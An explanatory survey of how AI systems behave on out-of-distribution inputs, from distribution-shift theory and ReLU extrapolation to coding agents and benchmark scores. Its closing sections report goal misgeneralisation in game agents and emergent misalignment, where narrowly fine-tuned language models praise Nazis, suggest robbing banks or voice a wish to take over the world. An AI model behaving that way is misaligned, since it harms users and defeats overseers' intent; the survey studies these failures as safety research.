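# Out-of-distribution behaviour of AI systems and whether compositional structure can bound it

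## What it means for an input to be out of distribution, and what a guarantee is

An AI model learns from a limited set of examples, and people then use it on other cases. Many of these closely resemble the examples, but some don't, such as X-rays from a hospital with a different scanner, a road with snow on it, or a request that no user has made before. An input is out of distribution (OOD) when the process that produced the training examples would rarely or never produce it. Good scores on familiar cases are weak evidence of what a model will do with such an input.

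Researchers measure how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and engineers build detectors and fallbacks for them. A more ambitious idea is to use known structure to prove something about a model's output in advance. This may be possible if a new input consists of familiar parts, or belongs to a class whose relations to other classes someone has written down. The value of such a proof depends on its assumptions and on which kinds of unfamiliar input it covers.

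### Distribution shift

The training distribution is the probability distribution that generates the training examples, each a pair of an input x and its correct output y. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of cases that arise in use. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data "out of distribution" whenever the two distributions differ at all. This usage describes a whole data set, so a single input in the set may still be typical of the training distribution.

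*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, sorts distribution shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. The examples below concern a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays.

| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how often each input occurs, P(x) | the right output for a given input, P(y given x) | A new scanner gives pictures more contrast, and each picture still deserves the same diagnosis. |
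| Label shift | how often each output occurs, P(y) | what inputs with a given output look like, P(x given y) | More patients have pneumonia in winter, and pneumonia looks as it did in summer. |
| Concept shift | the right output for a given input, P(y given x) | nothing in particular | Doctors adopt a stricter definition, and some pictures that used to count as pneumonia no longer do. |

Naming a shift does not guarantee that the supposedly stable part is stable. According to Zhao, the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking whether that stability is believable. For example, if the new scanner also blurs the faint shadows that separate pneumonia from healthy tissue, the same blurred picture can belong to a sick or a healthy patient, so the shift is not purely covariate.

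### Rare inputs and inputs that never occurred

A change of density within the same support is a much milder problem than a change of support. Suppose that night scenes make up 1% of a classifier's training photographs but half of the photographs it classifies in use. Errors on night scenes then count fifty times as much as they did in training. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) consider the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability over all events that are not negligible in the test, which here is 1/50. They prove that the number of training examples sufficient for a given error grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of that ratio. In this example, fifty times the data, plus a little more for a logarithmic term, is enough to restore the old error rate. If the training set contained no night scenes, the ratio would be zero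 and the theorem would give no bound on the number of examples needed.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tests the two situations separately on networks that write computer programs. A change in density did little harm to the models with the most varied training sample, which solved about 19% of problems at the first attempt whether the test problems came from their own training distribution or from a differently weighted one. Programs whose behaviour lay outside the training support reduced the models' performance very little in relative terms, but programs with unseen syntactic structure reduced it a great deal. Difficulty outside the support therefore depends on the respect in which a case is new, so it helps to specify it.

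Factors make this possible. A factor is one of the separate properties or parts that make up a case. Suppose a factory trains a model on coloured tiles, and the training set holds seven of the nine kinds in this grid:

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | seen | seen | seen |
| Circle | seen | seen | unseen |
| Triangle | seen | unseen | seen |

A green circle is a new combination because the training data includes circles and green tiles but no green circles. Correct output on such combinations is compositional generalisation. An orange square requires interpolation, because orange lies between red and yellow in the spectrum. A blue square requires extrapolation, because blue lies past green, outside the range of hues in training. A star is also an unseen value, but shapes have no natural order, so there is no range from which to measure its distance.

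*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) defines the middle case precisely. Training and test must share no combination of the factor values that matter for the task, while the processes that generate images and labels stay the same. The paper grades difficulty by the number of factor values that a test case is guaranteed to share with its nearest training example. Across six image data sets and more than 5,000 trained models, no model generalised properly under extrapolation, where that number is zero, and almost every model was perfect when all values matched. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared values.

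Whether an input counts as out of distribution depends on how inputs are described. Hardly any two photographs match in every pixel, so if photographs are described by their pixels, nearly every new one was not in the training data. A new photograph of a red square counts as familiar only because someone has decided that shape and colour matter.

### Why training data cannot settle an unseen case

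Suppose the model sorts tiles into a left and a right bin. Rule A sends circles left and everything else right. Rule B does the same, except that it sends green circles right. The two rules agree on all seven kinds of tile in training, so no number of additional tiles of those kinds can distinguish them.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs with known labels. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the known labels, and for any unseen input they divide evenly among the k possible labels. In the tile grid, four rules fit the seven known labels, whatever those labels are, and two of the rules send green circles left while the other two send them right.

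*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) contains a theorem showing that learning can fail even when the training distribution covers infinitely many points, if it does not cover all of them, because two candidate rules may differ only on the uncovered part. For example, someone who has seen the label of every even number may know nothing about the labels of odd numbers. Zhao's general argument considers a set of inputs that has probability zero in training and positive probability in use. Two labelling rules can agree everywhere else and give opposite labels on this set. Both rules produce the same training data, so any learner returns the same model for both, and for at least one of them the model is wrong on at least half of the set, by probability.

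In philosophy, this problem is known as the "new riddle of induction", which Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Goodman invented the word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines as applying to anything that is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. No emerald changes colour under this definition. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. For the first emerald examined after t, one hypothesis predicts green and the other blue.

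The obvious objection is that "grue" is a contrived word because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. He used a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", and the two languages are formally symmetrical. Goodman argued that people prefer "green" because they have used it in so many earlier predictions, but this explains their choice without proving it right.

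Aaronson and colleagues restate the riddle for neural networks. Suppose the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph of a cat or a dog. One rule identifies the animal, and another does the same but swaps the answer if the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent either with nearly equal ease, but the second is wrong on every photograph with a yellow pixel.

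Most people would prefer the simpler rule, which is usually good advice in practice but hard to justify with a proof. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, in arithmetic modulo 19, with three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both fit, but the first sends 0 to 0 and the second sends 0 to 9. The first belongs to the family of 361 linear functions, and the second belongs to a family of the same size, the functions that begin with x³ − 4x² and leave the last two coefficients free, so family size gives no reason to prefer either. A good record for simplicity on earlier problems doesn't settle the choice either, because the same count applies to a sequence of problems, with the next problem in place of the unseen input. Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring short programs, with length measured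 relative to the information already available. This is still an assumption, and some philosophers dispute it.

Any guarantee about unseen cases therefore contains an assumption that did not come from the training data, and it is useful to find that assumption and ask whether it is true. This does not make generalisation hopeless, since people and machines manage it all the time.

### Assumptions from structure

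Aaronson and colleagues offer sparsity as one candidate. They assume that the true rule depends on at most k of the n available features, and the learner considers only rules of that kind. With enough examples, every such rule that fits the training data has low error on any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that the true rule or the learned rule uses. Everything else about the test distribution may differ arbitrarily. Not knowing which features matter adds only modestly to the number of examples required, which grows with the logarithm of n.

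The guarantee depends on the rule the model learned. If the model learned to tell cats from dogs by the corner pixel, the guarantee no longer holds once that pixel changes, even if the cats and dogs themselves don't.

In the tile example, sparsity helps if the right bin depends on only one feature. Rule B is then ruled out because it needs two, and Rule A carries over to green circles as long as the mix of shapes stays about the same. If the right bin depends on shape and colour together, the theorem does not apply, because both features are relevant and green circles had probability zero in training. A guarantee for new combinations of relevant factors needs a further assumption about how the factors work together.

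Composition means building a whole from parts using a rule, called the composition function, that combines the parts' contributions. The function is additive if it just sums the contributions. An interaction is the part of a combination's effect that this sum leaves out.

If a red square costs 5, a green square 7 and a red circle 6, and prices are additive in colour and shape, then a green circle must cost 8, even if nobody has made one. If the factory charges extra for green glaze on curved edges, that prediction is wrong, and nobody could tell from the three known prices. There are also theorems of this type for learned models, under stricter conditions.

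An ontology is a formal list of classes and relations, with axioms such as "every dog is an animal". The axioms also apply to unseen members of a class, so a program can reject the output "dog, but not an animal" for any picture.

### Kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, a property holds for every case in a stated set or with a stated probability. Four kinds are common, and they differ considerably in what they establish.

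| Guarantee | What it assumes | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error stays below a limit | Cases in use come from the training distribution, or from one that overlaps with it in a known way; the true rule is among those the learner considers | Over the distribution as a whole, for no particular input |
| Worst-case error stays below a limit | The case or environment in use belongs to a stated set, and something ties the right answers there to the training data | For every member of the set |
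| Outputs or effects conform to a specification | The specification expresses what people want; for effects, a model of the world is accurate enough | For every input that the proof covers |
| The probability of harm stays below a limit | A definition of harm, and assumptions about the data or the candidate theories of the world | For the situations that the theories describe, with some harm still possible |

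Average error gives the weakest guarantee for unusual cases. A model with 1% error may be wrong on every night scene if night scenes make up 1% of the distribution. Worst-case guarantees fix this by bounding the error in every environment in a set, but their usefulness depends on which set is chosen. Zhao points out that too large a set includes environments with arbitrary labels, which makes the task impossible, while too narrow a set may leave out the shift that occurs.

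Conformity to a specification is an attractive guarantee because it can hold for all inputs, familiar or not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the most developed version. The scheme has a specification of acceptable effects, a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound relative to that model. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if possible with a margin of pessimism, which is a demanding requirement. An output can also conform and still be false. For example, "dog, animal" satisfies the axiom that dogs are animals even when the picture shows a cat.

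When no full proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper bound on the probability of a violation or, weaker still, an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives cautious bounds of this kind from data, under explicit assumptions about how the data arise. It treats harm as a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on which theory of the world is true. Presumably no such bound can account for a mechanism missing from every candidate theory.

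Testing alone also assumes that conditions will stay the same after the test. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without intervention, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. (This is a little generous, because a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without failure about 37% of the time.) But human drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles once they are used to them, and the estimate would then no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues advise treating distribution shift as a certainty, because powerful AI systems will themselves create new situations.

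### Why "in distribution" is hard to establish for language models

Every definition so far refers to the training distribution, which outsiders usually cannot inspect when the system is a large language model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training data was among the topics about which they were most opaque. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the evaluations it reported.

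Openly released models are better documented, but their documentation is still incomplete. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 releases with downloadable weights, 14 of which also came with substantial access to training data and code. None met the criterion for overlap between training and test data, three met the one for the mix of subject domains, and two met the one for the mix of languages. A release failed a criterion if its documents fell short of it, so some releases failed on overlap even though their developers reported it for selected benchmarks.

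The size of training sets is a separate difficulty, and it is clearest in image models. ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test, adds distortions such as blur and compression artefacts to photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these distortions are no longer out of distribution for models trained on web images, many of which are already blurred or compressed. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to similar distortions during training.

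*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) gives direct evidence for that suspicion by testing CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When trained only on natural photographs, up to 57 million of them, CLIP did substantially worse on drawings and other renditions than when trained on an equally large set that included such images. Much of CLIP's apparent generalisation to new visual styles came from having those styles in its training data.

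Researchers who want to know for certain whether an input is out of distribution have to limit which models they study. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and text, could check whether its test cases were out of distribution only for models with disclosed training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of GPT-4-written stories that should contain essentially no spelling mistakes. The experimenters then insert one typo into a chosen share of the words, so they know how far each test text departs from anything the model has read.

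## What neural networks output far from their training data

A neural network returns an output for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. In that case, no training example has corrected the output, but the network's architecture and trained weights still determine it. Researchers worked out much of the mechanism between 2018 and 2023, on networks far smaller than today's language models.

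### Straight lines outside the training range

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums them with a learned constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. One common function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph has two straight pieces, so a network of such units is piecewise linear. The possible inputs divide into finitely many regions, and within each region every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

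For example, the two-unit network ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1) equals x² at 0, 1 and 2, so it would have zero error on training data consisting of those three points. But above 1 it is the line 3x − 2, so at x = 10 it gives 28 instead of 100.

Something similar happens in larger networks when an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, which moves it along a ray from the origin. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the ray eventually enters a region and never leaves it. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must run out of new ones to enter. From there on, every output changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows.

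Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of ReLU networks usually become nearly linear just outside the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions in that region, and the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that in an idealised network with two layers, infinite width and infinitesimal training steps, the slope approaches a fixed value at a rate of one over the distance. ReLU networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

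Straight-line extrapolation is correct for a linear function, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin. ReLU(x) equals x for all positive numbers and 0 for all negative ones, so a network trained only on positive examples of the function x could learn ReLU(x) instead. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or kept some inputs positive, errors outside the training range became much larger.

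The same paper contains an early example of structure helping extrapolation. The shortest distance to a town is the minimum, over the neighbouring towns, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. If the architecture takes the minimum, which is a non-linear operation, the learned part only has to add. Addition is linear, so straight-line extrapolation is then correct. With suitable architectures, inputs and training data, graph neural networks predicted well on graphs of unseen sizes and structures, but someone had to know the task well enough to supply the non-linear operation.

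### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the probability of the leading class is e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. If both logits are ten times as large, the probability rises to 0.99995, because with two classes softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which grows from 1 to 10.

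Moving outwards along a ray has nearly the same effect. In the last region the ray enters, each logit is a slope times the distance, plus a constant. As the distance grows, the constants become negligible, the gap between the two highest logits grows in proportion to the distance, and the probability of the leading class tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes share exactly the same weights within a region. The leading class is the one with the largest slope in that direction, and the input need not resemble any training example of that class. Dividing all logits by a fixed number, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the probability gets close to 1.

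The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and the ray soon leaves the set of valid pictures. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit helps by brightening images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median brightening factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They then returned the pixel values to the valid range. On each of the four data sets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images received more than 95% confidence. Training the CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about noise raised its median factor to 45.3 but did not remove the effect.

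Ordinary unrelated pictures had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence fell from 95% on its own test photographs to 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. That is still far above the 10% that an even guess would give.

### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that this drop in confidence was part of a wider pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, outputs moved towards a constant close to the best answer a network could give without seeing its input. For a classifier trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs, that answer is "70% cat" for every picture.

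They tested networks on eight data sets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise or sketches instead of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, they trained a small classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant. The pattern held for three loss functions and for convolutional networks and transformers.

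According to Kang and colleagues, the pattern arises because each layer's weights come to respond during training mainly to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input falls partly outside those directions, so its signal weakens from layer to layer, and the biases, which don't depend on the input, determine more of the output. In the trained networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant.

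Suppose the biases in the cat and dog classifier favour cats by 0.85 on the logit scale, which corresponds to a 70% probability of "cat". A familiar picture of a dog adds −4, which lowers the probability to 4%. If an unfamiliar picture of a dog produces a tenth of that signal, it adds only −0.4, which lowers the probability to 61%.

Rising confidence and drift towards a constant occur under different changes to the input. Multiplying an input by a large number keeps its pattern and strengthens every signal without limit. Rotating a digit or replacing a photograph with a sketch leaves the input about the same size but changes its pattern, so the learned features respond less. Noise in a picture also usually changes the pattern, whereas a sensor reading that is a thousand times its normal value is closer to the scaling in the theorem.

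Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict precisely when the drift occurs, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. Their measurements are also averages over whole data sets, so a network can still give a confident wrong answer to a single strange input. The constant is not always cautious either. If 99% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the best constant answer is "99% healthy", which is a poor default for a scan unlike any in that set.

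### Features that predict the label only in training

Some failures involve inputs that are unusual only in how they combine familiar features. Xu and colleagues mention a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. There, the background predicts the label perfectly, as the corner pixel did in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

Training may favour the background over the animal's shape, as a simple example shows. Suppose a classifier scores each picture as w₁ × shape + w₂ × background. Shape is 1 for a camel and −1 for a cow. Background is 2 for sand and −2 for grass; these values are larger because the background fills more of the picture. Every camel in training stands on sand and every cow on grass. Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁ because the background value is twice the shape value in every example. If training stops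 at weights of 1 and 2, a camel on sand scores 1 + 4 = 5, or 99.3% confidence in "camel". A cow on sand scores −1 + 4 = 3, so the classifier is 95% confident that the cow is a camel.

The tendency of a network's outputs to drift towards a constant offers little protection when the network sees a cow on sand, because sand is familiar and the network still responds strongly to it. Photographs of cows on sand would fix the problem if someone thought to add them to the training data. The next section describes how agents can acquire wrong goals in much the same way.

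### Language models and unfamiliar programming languages

The theorems about rays have little bearing on language models, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list and cannot be scaled up like a numeric input. The evidence on these models comes from experiments.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The top models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The models were then asked to write the same programs in five esoteric languages, which people invent mostly for amusement. Brainfuck has eight commands and a tape of memory cells, Befunge-98 programs run across a two-dimensional grid, Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds programs only by applying functions to other functions, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. All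 five languages can express any algorithm. GitHub, the largest public host of code, had 684,596 projects tagged as Python and 11 tagged as Shakespeare.

The best result in any esoteric language was 11.2%. No model solved a single problem above the easiest of the four levels, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. Three solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of attempts by GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March 2026, failed before they could run. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid code, but many computed the wrong thing.

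Difficulty, as well as unfamiliarity, could have caused the collapse, since the inventors of these languages made them hard on purpose. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone cannot explain it, because similar models solve olympiad mathematics, but they acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could settle the question.

A few months later, members of the same group obtained very different scores on the same problems. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, ran models as coding agents that could edit files, run programs without limit and submit each solution up to three times. The table compares GPT-5.4's results in the two experiments at its highest reasoning setting. The second experiment left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

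| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best of five prompting methods | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, then tested the results and reused the pieces. In one case Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-byte program, which passed every test.

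When Sharma and colleagues prohibited such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79. It had solved only five in the earlier experiment, so unlimited test runs and a lasting workspace presumably helped as well. The weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, averaged only 11.3% across the four languages with the same tools. Written advice to use generators made little difference to weaker agents. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice, but 64 when given working helper code. A model's score on an unfamiliar task can therefore depend heavily on whether it can translate the task into something familiar and check the translation.

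### Changes in what users write

Most shifts in everyday use are less extreme than the shift to esoteric languages. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied real prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by date, user type and location, and fine-tuned 81 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on different portions. Each model then answered prompts from another portion, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was better than that of a model trained on data that matched those prompts.

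The models with mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons on average. An answer can lose narrowly and still be good, so this does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity of the prompts (random samples: 0.96) | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

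The similarity measure, MAUVE, compares how two collections of texts are distributed in a space that represents meaning, and a score of 1 means no difference. Prompts from different types of user were the most similar of the three by this measure, yet the mismatched models lost almost as often as they did across locations. A small measured shift therefore does not guarantee a small effect. The result for dates was milder, perhaps partly because the competing model's training data covered both the earlier and later months.

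Typing errors are an even smaller change. *At the Edge of Understanding*, described in the previous section, trains a small language model on stories without typos and then adds typos. To see what changes inside the model, the experimenters use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity (512 numbers) as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 4,096. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activity accurately and penalises it for using many features strongly.

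The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, with no sharp threshold, and was nearly 30% higher when every word contained a typo. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that signals are weaker on unfamiliar inputs, because this experiment counted active features rather than measuring signal strength.

The experimenters also added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. With 5% of words misspelled, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. In most cases, the reasoning model's written reasoning showed that it had detected the typos. More features became active in Llama when typos were added, but this doesn't prove that they caused the errors. Llama's training text surely included misspellings,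 and a typo also changes how a word splits into tokens, so the drop may not be due to unfamiliarity alone. A later section covers the separate difficulties raised by problems that are longer or deeper than those in training.

### What a score shows when the training data are unknown

Low scores on new tasks can become outdated quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The revised edition of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model at the March 2026 release scored 0.50%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which included features OpenAI designed to manage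 the model's context.

A later model beat the March score within six months, so that score was not a lasting limit on new tasks. The cause of the rise is less clear. The later model may be better at working out unfamiliar rules, but its developers may also have trained it on similar games, which would have made the test games more familiar to it than to the models tested in March. Keeping the test games private prevents training on those exact games, but not on others like them.

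Whether an input is unfamiliar to a model can also depend on which stage of training is considered. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that training has several stages, each with its own data. A model first learns from a huge body of text and later from examples of instructions and good responses. A coding request in an unusual format may resemble plenty of the early text but none of the later examples. The model may then fail to follow the instruction even though it has the necessary knowledge. When the data for a stage are secret, outsiders cannot check whether this explains a failure.

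Comparisons within a single model are more informative because they hold its training data fixed. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% must come from the harness or from chance, and GPT-5.4's improvement in Whitespace from 0% to 100% did not require a new model. Neither comparison measures the model's earlier exposure to such tasks. Sharma and Chopra suggest testing this more directly by inventing a small programming language and varying how much of it a model sees in training. This would change the language's familiarity without changing its difficulty.

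## What agents do in environments they were not trained in

An agent takes a series of actions in an environment, and each action affects what it encounters next. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards certain outcomes and adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The rewards don't specify what the agent should do in situations that never occur in training. Just as a classifier can learn to recognise sand instead of camels, an agent can learn a different goal from the intended one if both earn the same reward in training.

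### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

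In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents. A better reward would not have prevented the failure in CoinRun, because the agent was already being rewarded for getting the coin.

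To decide whether an agent "appears to pursue" a goal, the paper compares the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability of the same path if it were following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence from the games comes from watching what the agents do.

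A score alone can misleadingly suggest partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Even "go right" was a guess about what the agent had learned, because "go to the wall" also fitted the training levels. To test which goal it had learned, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. One part of the agent chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases, so no single goal explained both parts.

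Agents in other games learned different substitutes. One agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. Another was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it was rewarded for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

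More variety in training can help, but only if it separates the factors the agent might confuse. The CoinRun levels already had many different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze with cheese in the upper right corner, however, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region. All these remedies require someone to suspect which two factors the agent might confuse. The next two sections cover detecting such failures in use and having the agent ask for help.

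### Narrow fine-tuning and unrelated questions

Language models can also learn something broader than their trainers intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller data set. The data set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. These included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and a stated wish to take over the world. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

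The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in the original controls, the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write flawed code, as well as on the code itself.

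Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A grader supplies only a score, so the model could not have copied malice from example answers. Its earlier training had presumably made such behaviour easy to bring out.

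In the broadest replication, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned two versions of each of 12 open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and compared how they completed 240 unfinished sentences. One of these began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure version wrote about threatening the person with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly worse after insecure code in each of two training runs.

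The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In the runs that showed it, the models had on average acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before any misalignment was detectable, so stopping early would usually have prevented it with little loss of that skill. Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, and early enough that stopping in time always meant losing more than a tenth of the skill being trained. This result is less surprising, because advice that endangers patients is much closer than flawed code to questions about harming people.

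### Why the effect spreads, and where

Wang and colleagues explain the spread by "personas", types of character that a model learned to imitate from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, described in the previous section, to find features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One of these features corresponded to a toxic character. Adding its direction to the internal activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting the direction from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering single features in open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

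*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) disputes that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character. The researchers used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the average fine-tuning question. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse order) across 12 combinations of model and data set. Models that were only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

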